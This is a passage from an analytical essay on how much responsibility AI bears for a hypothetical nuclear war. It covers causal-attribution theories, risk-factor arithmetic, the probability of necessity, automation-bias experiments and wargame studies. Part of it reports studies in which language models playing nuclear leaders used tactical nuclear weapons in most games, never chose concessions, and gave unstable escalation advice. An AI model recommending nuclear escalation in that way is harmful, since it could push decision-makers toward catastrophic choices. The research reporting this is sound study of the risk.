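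A software fault would still count as a cause, provided that faults remained rare or against the rules. But the leader's part would shrink if training and doctrine made it normal to trust a confident report. A world in which he doubted the report would then be less normal than the one that occurred, so under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule his trust would not be a cause. His order would still be a cause, but the software alone would explain why he gave it.

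The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock a related question, whether people can escape responsibility by getting a reputation for negligence. In the example, a homeowner asks a neighbour who is known to be unreliable to water the flowers, and the flowers die. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour is just as much to blame morally, but that people would see her as less of a cause and would assign some responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her. Similarly, people might see a supplier whose warning systems often fail as less of a cause, and assign some responsibility to the government that kept buying them.

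They answer the objection that their account is subjective by limiting what norms can affect. Once someone has chosen suitable variables, the equations describe what would happen if something were changed, and opinions about what is normal do not alter that. They argue that norms matter only when people assign responsibility for a particular outcome afterwards, and that no one should expect complete objectivity there. People must also defend the norms they use, as a lawyer would in court.

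Halpern concedes that a modeller could make any causal claim come out false by choosing a convenient ranking. But he argues that psychologists have identified much of what shapes people's sense of what is normal, such as frequency, morality and convention, and that the law has its own standards. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a crash can be a cause of the passenger's death if it was weaker than the legal minimum, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people will blame the circumstances of the crash.

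That answer works well for seat belts but less well for nuclear warning systems, because states have not agreed how often the software may be wrong or how far a leader should trust it. What usually happens may also differ from what ought to happen, and Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which should prevail. They cite an argument by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe that people single out causes to find something to correct. If that is the purpose, a bad habit deserves attention even if everyone has it. Investigators should then rank causes by how well the software ought to perform and how carefully leaders ought to use it, and the ranking will not change as AI becomes more common. But people who disagree about those standards will also disagree about how much of a war to attribute to AI.

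### The ranking in each case

In the Fear case, the rival's AI project and the leader's readiness to strike first are both actual causes of the war, but the leader's readiness is a much better cause. A world in which the project went ahead under a more patient leader would have been far more normal than one with no project and a leader still prepared to launch a preventive nuclear strike. The link from the project to the war was also sensitive, because the leader could easily have decided against a strike during the three weeks of argument. AI's part in the war is small, but it can be established without showing that the rival was reckless.

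AI ranks higher as a cause in the Information case than in any other. The leader's order is still the best single cause of the war, but the software fault ranks above the leader's trust in the report, whether or not anyone was careless. The strength of the link between the fault and the war depends on how many other leaders would also have launched, given the same report and the same 20 minutes.

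In the Time case, the opposing leader's decision, in a crisis, to fire weapons that might have been nuclear was more abnormal than using AI to guide them, so it ranks above the guidance as a cause. The rank of the responding leader's decision to launch depends on whether leaders in her position ought to wait for the weapons to land. The guidance ranks low on Woodward's measure because it would not have led to war without the crisis, the attack on the airfield and the vulnerable silos. But it is still a cause of the war, even though both leaders made their own choices after the engineers had finished their work, because it took away the time in which her staff could have seen the weapons turn.

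## The view that AI's share is the change it makes to the probability of war

Hart and Honoré, the American Law Institute, and Halpern and Hitchcock all start from a harm that has happened and trace it back to its causes. An official who wants to prevent a nuclear war has to start earlier, when there is only a chance that a leader will order one. For that official, AI's share in nuclear war is how much it changes that chance, regardless of who acts last.

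The main reason to ignore who acts last is that the last act hardly varies. Every war of this kind begins with a leader's order, however dangerous the decade, so the order can't explain why some decades are more dangerous than others. Similarly, every speeding death involves a driver who chose to speed, but a road engineer who looked only at that choice would never find out that wider lanes make people drive faster.

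Attribution by the last act is also easy to manipulate. Suppose that a government lets software launch its missiles and then, after protests, has an officer press the button whenever the software recommends a launch. If the officer always follows the recommendation, there will be as many wars as before, but none will be attributed to AI. This way of measuring AI's share of the danger is therefore of little use to anyone trying to reduce it.

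### Misuse, accident and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) similarly criticized the way most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. They objected that both categories tend to cover "only the last step in a causal chain". Analysts who rely on them look for a malicious user to restrain or an engineer to train better, and miss how a technology changes what sensible people have reason to do.

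They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how AI changes people's incentives and surroundings. It applies where the level of risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide. A technology can raise the risk of war even when it works as its makers intended, as some historians think railways did in 1914.

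Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crisis in which AI has made a state's nuclear forces easier to find. The state would then be under pressure to escalate first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The fighting that followed might not involve any AI system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that it would still be correct to say that AI had raised the risk of nuclear war. They leave open how plausible the scenario is.

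They also consider how competition influences AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. States face similar pressure. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Rivalry can increase the use of military AI and also make war more likely for other reasons, which makes AI's own effect harder to isolate.

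Later writers disagreed about what "structural" means. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structural risk as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate class of risks. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a result of incentives, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk from AI is structural. One can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk. They also describe "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", in which the proximate cause of the harm may have nothing to do with AI. One example is a nuclear war like the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

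Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as a class of harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Read literally, this definition excludes all three hypothetical wars, because the leader in each case could have prevented the war by refusing to launch. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version handles these cases better because it concerns the level of risk. One leader's refusal would prevent one war, but other leaders would still face the same pressures in later crises.

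None of these definitions measures how much AI contributes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) points out that people use "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. "AI is a nuclear risk" could therefore mean that AI might launch missiles, that it might lead a person to launch them, or that it makes a launch more likely by some amount. A government needs an estimate of that amount to judge how worried to be.

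### Ord's test

The philosopher Toby Ord made the idea of such an amount more precise in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, or risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* summarises his definition of an existential risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor reduces that probability. Ord told the writer Andy Fitch in an interview that a risk factor need not be able to destroy humanity's future by itself.

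Ord measures a risk factor by imagining a button that would remove it and asking how far the total risk would fall. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he applies this test to war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and guesses that a button guaranteeing no such war would remove about a tenth of that risk, or about one chance in 60. This is far more than the risk he assigns to asteroids, which is well below 1%, although asteroids could destroy humanity directly. Tse (2018) compares great power conflict to tobacco, which contributes to deaths from several diseases.

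In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) applied Ord's concept to AI that already existed. They argued that even a belief that the other side is winning an AI race could be a risk factor, because it may discourage cooperation and make armed conflict more likely. They described how such effects might work but did not estimate AI's net effect.

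Adapting Ord's test to nuclear war takes two substitutions. The catastrophe becomes a nuclear war, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival, and the factor becomes AI:

AI's contribution = (chance of nuclear war with AI) − (chance of nuclear war without AI)

Anyone using this test has to specify what the button removes, because removing all AI would have a different effect from removing it only from warning systems. A defence ministry will usually learn more from the narrower test, because it can take software out of a warning system.

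Ord also warned 80,000 Hours that the concept is dangerous, because almost anything can be a risk factor. People could use it to justify working on whatever they already cared about. The test offers some protection against this because it puts a number on a factor's effect, which may be real but too small to deserve much attention.

### A launch as one more probability

A leader's decision enters this calculation as a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose a nuclear war requires a grave crisis, a leader who comes to believe during it that waiting would be fatal, and a decision to launch because of that belief. The chance of war by this path is the probability of the crisis, times the probability of the belief given the crisis, times the probability of the decision given both.

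In an invented example, the chance of a grave crisis over the next decade is 10% without AI. In such a crisis, there is a 10% chance that a leader comes to believe that waiting is fatal, and a 20% chance that a leader who believes this launches. The chance of war is therefore 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.20%. If AI raises the three figures to 12%, 15% and 25%, the chance of war becomes 0.45%, so AI's contribution is 0.25 percentage points.

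In this example the leader is free to refuse, and with AI still refuses three times out of four. Fear of a rival's lead could make a crisis more likely, or make the leader more likely to believe that waiting is fatal. False or unverifiable information could also affect that belief, and a shortage of time could make a leader who holds it more likely to launch. A fuller model would add other paths, such as a launch by a leader who does not hold that belief.

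The figures also show how modest changes combine:

| What AI changes | Chance of war over the decade | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.20% | 0 |
| Only the chance of a crisis | 12% × 10% × 20% = 0.24% | 0.04 |
| Only the chance of the belief | 10% × 15% × 20% = 0.30% | 0.10 |
| Only the chance of a launch | 10% × 10% × 25% = 0.25% | 0.05 |
| All three | 12% × 15% × 25% = 0.45% | 0.25 |

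Made separately, the three changes add a total of 0.19 points, but together they add 0.25, because each makes the others more dangerous. An extra crisis does more harm if leaders in crises are also quicker to believe the worst. The chance of war more than doubles even though no single probability does, so an analyst who examined each change alone might dismiss all three. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a more dramatic version of the same concern, holds that many smaller disruptions from AI could weaken societies until a triggering event causes a collapse they cannot recover from.

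If the war would kill 50 million people, a difference of 0.25 percentage points amounts to 125,000 deaths on average over the decade. An official deciding how much to spend on making military AI safer needs this difference, not the ratio between the two chances. If AI raised the chance of war from 0.0020% to 0.0045%, the ratio would be the same, but the average number of deaths would be only 1,250.

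### The question after a war

Once a war has happened, people will ask whether that war would have happened without AI. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that it would not have. To see how it follows from the same figures, imagine 10,000 decades like the one in the example. With AI, 45 of them contain a nuclear war. Without AI, 20 of them would. If AI never prevents a war, those 20 are among the 45, and the other 25 happened only because of AI. An investigator who knew only that a war had occurred should therefore put the probability that it needed AI at 25 in 45:

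(0.45 − 0.20) / 0.45 ≈ 56%

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out two conditions for this formula to be correct. The first is that nothing else differs between the situations being compared. If decades with more military AI also had more hostile governments, a simple comparison would attribute some of the effects of hostility to AI. The second is *monotonicity*, which here means that AI never prevents a war that would otherwise have happened. Without monotonicity, the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 100%.

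AI might also make a war larger, turning a limited strike into a full exchange. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to ordered outcomes, such as no war, a limited war and a full exchange. An investigator could then ask whether the outcome would have been different without AI, or whether it would have been a particular milder one. Here too, assuming monotonicity narrows the range of possible answers.

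The investigator should revise the 56% probability of necessity as facts about the war come in. If the crisis would have happened without AI, and such crises are no different from those AI brought about, only AI's effects on the belief and the launch still matter, and the probability falls to 47%. If the leader would also have believed that waiting was fatal without AI, only the rise from 20% to 25% in the chance of a launch is left, and the probability is 5/25, or 20%. But if a recording shows that the leader was about to stand the forces down when a false AI report came in, the probability is close to 100%.

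This method can give a different answer from Hitchcock's when a war had a backup cause. If a radar officer would have misread the same signals a minute after the AI did, Hitchcock still counts the AI report as an actual cause, but the probability of necessity is zero. Zero is the more useful answer for a government deciding whether to remove the software, because removing it would not have prevented that war. The government would also need to fix the officer's procedures.

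### Why a doubled risk matters in court

In most civil cases in England and the United States, a claimant has to show that a disputed fact is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. To show that a harm would not have happened without some factor, the claimant therefore needs a probability of necessity above 50%. Under the two conditions above, the factor must have more than doubled the risk. If the risk exactly doubles, from 0.20% to 0.40%, half of the wars would have happened anyway, so the probability of necessity is exactly 50%, which is not enough.

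Epidemiologists call the ratio of the two risks the *relative risk*. In the example it is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25, and the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/2.25, again 56%. On these figures alone, a claimant could narrowly meet the civil standard for factual cause. The claimant would still have to show that someone was careless and that the war fell within the scope of liability.

Courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1995), two boys born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, which their mothers had taken for morning sickness. A federal appeals court held that their statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of such defects. The evidence did not show this, and the boys lost the case.

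The threshold can produce odd results. If AI raised the chance of war to 0.39%, the probability of necessity would be 49%, and on statistics alone every claimant would lose, although 19 of every 39 wars would be due to AI. At 0.41%, the probability of necessity would be 51%, and every claimant would meet the standard. The rule is reasonable for a judge who has to choose between two parties in one dispute, but it is a poor way to decide whether a danger deserves attention, because a factor that raises the chance of nuclear war by 95% matters even though it doesn't double it.

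Even when the relative risk is below two, the probability that AI made the difference may exceed one half. Tian and Pearl's formula gives only a minimum for that probability unless monotonicity holds, and facts about the particular war may raise it well above the average.

### Can a free choice have a probability?

Nuclear deterrence depends on treating leaders' free choices as more or less likely. A state that spends billions on submarines is trying to reduce the chance that a foreign leader will freely choose to attack it. People who accept Hart and Honoré's view may object that a free choice has no probability, but if that were so, nobody could say that deterrence had reduced the chance of an attack. Insurers likewise estimate how many burglaries a district will have next year without supposing that anything forces the burglars to commit them.

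The probabilities in these examples are judgments based on evidence, not forces acting on the person. Ord told Fitch that scientists usually establish a small probability by running many trials, which is impossible for a catastrophe that can happen only once. He therefore relies on "evidential probabilities", based on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning. He admits that these are less certain and that people who use them may overreact.

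The objection is stronger against the probability of necessity. If a choice is free in the strong sense that nothing beforehand settles it, there may be no fact about what the leader would have done without AI. Sorting the 45 wars into 20 that would have happened anyway and 25 that would not assumes such a fact exists in every case. The objection is weaker against the estimate made before the war, because AI can raise the chance of a launch from 20% to 25% even if nothing settles what the leader will do. Someone who believes in this kind of freedom can still use the 56%, but only as the share of the chance of war that AI added.

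### One leader is not a sample

Nobody can compare thousands of leaders in nuclear crises the way epidemiologists compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers, and an average may not apply to the person who gave the order. Suppose the cautious candidate and the hawkish one from the earlier example are equally likely to be in office. Without AI, a cautious leader who believed that waiting was fatal would launch with probability 5%, and a hawkish leader who believed the same would launch with probability 35%. AI adds five percentage points to each, so the average rises from 20% to 25%, the figures used above.

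If the crisis and the belief would have come anyway, the average probability of necessity is 20%. It is 5/40, or 12.5%, for a war that the hawk started and 5/10, or 50%, for a war that the cautious leader started. AI added five percentage points in both cases, but the hawk was already more likely to launch. An investigator who knows which leader was in office should use that leader's figure, while a planner who doesn't know who will win the next election should use the average. The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful about which figure applies, but it does not show that no figure applies.

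The lack of data is a harder problem. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, a 40-fold range. The probability of necessity is less affected by this kind of uncertainty because it depends only on the ratio of the two risks. In the example, AI multiplies the three probabilities by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.25, so it multiplies the overall risk by 2.25. If the starting chance of a crisis were 1% instead of 10%, the probability of necessity would still be 56%.

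But nobody knows the multipliers precisely either. If each were a tenth smaller, the relative risk would be 1.64 and the probability of necessity 39%, which is below the civil standard. Evidence about nuclear crises will probably never be good enough to rule out errors of that size. There can be good evidence that AI has raised the risk without good evidence that it has more than doubled it.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

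Suppose better relations between the great powers would cut the chance of a grave crisis from 12% to 3%, with everything else as in the example. The chance of war would fall by three quarters, so by the same method bad relations account for 75% of that chance. AI's share is 56%, so the two shares add up to 131%. The leader's order adds another 100%, because none of these wars could begin without it.

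The arithmetic is correct because many of the wars require both bad relations and AI, and each factor gets full credit for any war that would not have happened without it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that risk factors do not have to add up to one, because they overlap. A war already prevented by removing one factor cannot be prevented again by removing another.

The leader's share is 100% whatever AI's share is, so an AI share of 56% does not reduce the leader's to 44%. Nor does the leader's share reduce AI's. Because the shares can add up to more than 100%, they are unsuitable for dividing compensation among defendants, whose payments must add up to the total owed. A government can use the shares to compare remedies, provided that it recalculates the benefit of each remaining remedy after adopting one.

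### A number without a culprit

In the Fear, Information and Time cases as described, the probability of necessity is about 100%, because none of the wars would have happened without AI. It would be the same even if the rival in the Fear case had behaved responsibly and the developer in the Information case had been careless. The calculation uses only the chances of war with and without AI, so what anyone knew, intended or owed to others does not affect the result.

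The terms used for AI risks can imply who is to blame, which a change in the probability of war does not. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complains that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. Krueger prefers "structural", but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this term sounds to him as if no person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Google DeepMind's definition fits Shah's reading, since it describes structural risks as cases in which no single agent is at fault.

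Deciding who is to blame for an increase in the probability of war requires evidence about what each party knew and could have done, which the size of the increase does not provide. AI could add 0.25 percentage points to that probability because one supplier hid a defect, because twenty governments each took a small risk they thought their rivals were taking, or because careful engineers built something whose effect on other countries nobody foresaw. Two warning systems that raise false alarms equally often and that leaders trust equally add the same amount to the risk of war, even if one supplier spent years testing its system and the other falsified its test results.

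## How free and informed a leader is when AI supplies the picture

Only Hart and Honoré's view can clear a careless developer on the ground that the leader chose freely and knew the facts. It therefore depends more than the others on evidence about what leaders know when software helps describe a crisis to them. The same evidence helps to estimate probabilities, since the chance that a leader would launch on a false report is one of the figures to be multiplied.

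To show that a leader's choice was uninformed, an investigator would have to show that the leader believed something false about the attack or the AI system's reliability, and would probably have held fire with an accurate picture. Proof that the system's report was false would not be enough. A leader who wanted a war and used the report as a pretext was not misled. Nor was a leader who knew that such warnings are wrong half the time and launched anyway, because that was a deliberate gamble. Whether the choice was free is a separate question, which depends on the consequences of waiting and whether the leader had time to ask a question and hear the answer.

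Nobody can test this on presidents in real crises, so researchers have studied how other people use advice from machines. They look for *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence shows it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

### Cadets, aircraft and wrong advice

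In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The 702 came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

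The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether participants heard that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
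| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| After advice from an extensively tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| After advice from a source still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| After advice from AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| After advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when AI recommended it (easier rounds, adjusted for differences between participants) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

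The paper also reports higher overall rates of changing answers, 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public by either measure. They also paid attention to how well tested the source was, while the public hardly did. Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They suggest that military education explains it but admit they cannot prove this. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The public sample also came from nine countries, and its practice score was barely better than guessing. Someone who abandons a guess because a machine disagrees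 is not ignoring good evidence, so part of the public's apparent automation bias may be ordinary uncertainty.

The paper's other main result is much weaker. It reports that the public rejected right advice from AI in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, but that they followed wrong advice in only 9.0% and 3.9%. These are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice. Since the advice was right in about half of those trials, the first two figures would mean that people rejected right advice about 90% of the time, which is hardly believable. The count seems to include everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. Those people agreed with the AI, so their answers aren't evidence of aversion to it.

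The figures for wrong advice have a similar problem. They are too low because they include participants whose first answer was already wrong, who had no right answer to give up. If first answers were right about as often as during practice, a rough estimate is that wrong advice overturned 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'.

### From a cadet to a head of state

The cadets could see the aircraft and compare it with a guide, whereas a president in a nuclear crisis hears a summary from people who have seen other people's summaries. The cadets are more like the two officers who passed on the false report in the Information case. For officers like them, the experiment is good evidence that people who can check a machine will sometimes fail to, and that telling people how well tested a system is can change how much they rely on it.

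The harder rounds are closer to the leader's position, because one of the three features was completely hidden and participants could not always work out the right answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues sensibly left these rounds out when they measured automation bias, since following advice that one cannot check may be reasonable. But on Hart and Honoré's view, a choice made in this situation is uninformed. A leader can be mistaken about the facts without showing any bias. If he had contrary evidence and ignored it, he would still be mistaken, but he would bear more of the blame.

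A head of state also has minutes to decide where the cadets had seconds, makes the decision once instead of ten times, and knows that a mistake could kill millions. These differences could make the leader more careful. But the leader might also trust the system more, because the cadets' adviser was wrong half the time, whereas a real warning system would be right almost always. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The leader in the Information case heard that his system had never raised a false alarm. That record would make most people less watchful, including the officers who were supposed to check the system.

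The experiment covers only one kind of error, acting on bad advice. People can also fail to act because a machine gave no alert, for example if software fails to flag that a missile is on a test flight.

### Petrov and the Vincennes

In two incidents from the 1980s, people disagreed with a machine, once rightly and once wrongly. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

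Petrov's argument about the five missiles was strong. On the invented figures used earlier, an attack is about 50% likely after a single warning on a night of crisis. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. The probability of an attack then falls to about 2%. The argument depended on knowing how an American attack would probably look, which the satellites could not supply.

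The crew of the *Vincennes*, the cruiser in the *Koohi* case, made the opposite mistake when they shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this. The US military's own investigation suggests that the crew misread the system more than they overruled it. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a code used by Iranian fighters. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to compare one altitude reading with the next, which they did badly in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats.

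In both cases people judged the evidence partly by what they expected. Petrov did not expect a war to begin with five missiles, and the crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack. So a general instruction to distrust machines would have helped in Petrov's case but might have done harm on the *Vincennes*. Unlike the captain, Petrov knew his system's weaknesses and had a second source of evidence that did not depend on it.

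The *Vincennes* case also suggests that AI does not necessarily cause a mistaken decision made near an AI system. If software correctly reported that there was no attack, and frightened officers told the leader that there was one, the leader's choice would be uninformed, but the false information would have come from the officers. The software's designers could be responsible only if they had been careless in another way, for instance by making a correct reading hard to find.

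### What the models recommend

A system that describes a crisis may also suggest what to do about it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the King's College study that Singer criticised, Kenneth Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

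Only three of the games ended in all-out nuclear war, and critics have pointed out that GPT-5.2 did not choose either of the two attributed to it. To represent accidents, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a model's nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and simulated accidents turned both into all-out war. Payne reports this but also writes that the model "proved willing" to go that far, which its choices do not show. The criticism does not affect the finding about concessions, because no accident could have removed the options to concede.

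*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested what eight models would recommend in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers to the escalation questions, but recommended using them in less than 2%. The combined rate for threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

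The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who asks once would not discover this, and one who wants a particular answer could keep asking. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing that recommendation at least once. A leader who saw only that answer would be badly informed about what the model recommends, even if nobody had altered the answer.

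Both studies used models that newer models now outperform, and neither measured how people act on the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions to compare with the models' answers, and they call for research on whether a model's tendencies change human decisions. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a paper at a June conference, argues that AI decision support may bias nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. This is plausible, but a model's preference for threats is evidence for it only if officials give the model's recommendations some weight. Few experiments have used military participants. Kahn and colleagues describe theirs as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, but it involved aircraft, not a crisis that anyone could escalate.

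### Leaders who trust themselves

Singer thinks that top officials would give such advice very little weight. He argues in AI Frontiers that leaders would not blindly follow a machine they disagreed with, because politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. He also notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so a leader who deferred to it on a nuclear launch would get no credit from voters.

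Like his arguments about delegation, this does not cover a leader whose own judgement already depends on what software reported. Such a leader can believe a single report of incoming missiles without trusting AI overall, especially when a general presents it and nobody mentions that AI produced it.

Self-confidence may even make the problem worse. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A leader who already suspects an attack would then mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists overconfidence and the illusion of validity, an unjustified faith in one's own predictions, among the biases that matter in nuclear decisions. She thinks they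 matter particularly in newer nuclear powers, where many leaders face few institutional limits. Such leaders might well ignore AI output that contradicts their views and cite output that supports them.

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could bring about such a war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions, which serve people well in most of life, may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. A leader with too much to read and too little time will rely on such reactions more.

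One of the blind spots is *psychic numbing*, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Two million deaths may feel hardly worse than one million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychic numbing and related effects increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose.

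Singer wrote in June, before Slovic and Lin's article appeared, and his argument does not really answer theirs. He denies that leaders will defer to machines, while they worry about leaders who still decide for themselves but decide badly. Their case is weaker on what AI itself contributes. Numbing is much older than AI, and software that condenses a thousand reports into one page could relieve overload instead of adding to it, though the page might leave out the one report that casts doubt on the rest. The evidence on numbing supports Slovic and Lin's account of the human mind but does not measure how much AI amplifies the problem.

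Overload and numbing also differ under the intervening-act view. If a report that would have exposed a false alarm was on the leader's desk, unread among two hundred others, the leader did not know a relevant fact, and the choice was to that extent uninformed. A numbed leader knows how many people will die but does not feel the full weight of that number. This is a failure of judgement rather than a mistake of fact, and if it made a choice uninformed, hardly any decision to fight a large war would count as the leader's own.

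Forgeries can add to confusion during a crisis. The Irregular Warfare Center describes AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander seeming to declare a nuclear alert, which circulated on 10 May 2025, after India struck Pakistan. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields spread alongside it, faster than intelligence services could check them. The forgeries did not prevent India and Pakistan from agreeing to a ceasefire the same day. To show that such a recording had made a leader's choice uninformed, an investigator would need evidence that the leader believed it, or at least acted on the fear that it might be true.

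### When the other side's machine makes the threat

AI can also pressure a leader from outside, without supplying any of the leader's information. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, studied threats that a state backs with an automated launch system. They reasoned that a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but that a computer will carry it out anyway unless its programming prevents it. Handing the decision to a computer can therefore make the threat more credible.

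*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an experiment on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. More than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that the attack would be automatic if Russian sensors detected an intervention, and others that people would control it. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made the members of parliament nine percentage points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Perhaps automation made them less certain of their estimates, and they did not want to risk a launch.

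The experiment tests how a rival's AI affects a leader's willingness to fight, so it belongs to the fear route. It does not test how leaders use advice. The immediate result was greater caution, which would make war less likely in that crisis. But the 2025 study also found that an automated nuclear threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending than a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons did. That could make later crises worse. If the automated system did launch, no leader would have chosen that launch at the time, so the question would be whether the earlier decision to switch the system on was informed.

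These results also bear on freedom, because a serious threat can make a choice unfree and automation seems to make a threat harder to resist. But the participants who gave in chose not to fight. If a leader responded to the same threat by striking first, anyone who called that choice unfree would also have to argue that striking was a reasonable way to escape the threat.

### Measuring what the person adds

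If a leader nearly always does what a system recommends, it is natural to ask whether the leader is really deciding anything. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automation, proposed a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2020). They ask how well someone who knew the machine's output could predict the final action. Whatever remains unpredictable is the person's own contribution:

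person's share = H(action, given the machine's output) / H(action)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The share runs from 0, where the machine's output settles everything, to 1, where it makes no difference.

Imagine 100 exercises in which a system reports an attack 50 times, and a leader who never launches without a report.

| Launches after the 50 reports | Uncertainty about the order | Uncertainty left once the report is known | Leader's share |
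|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
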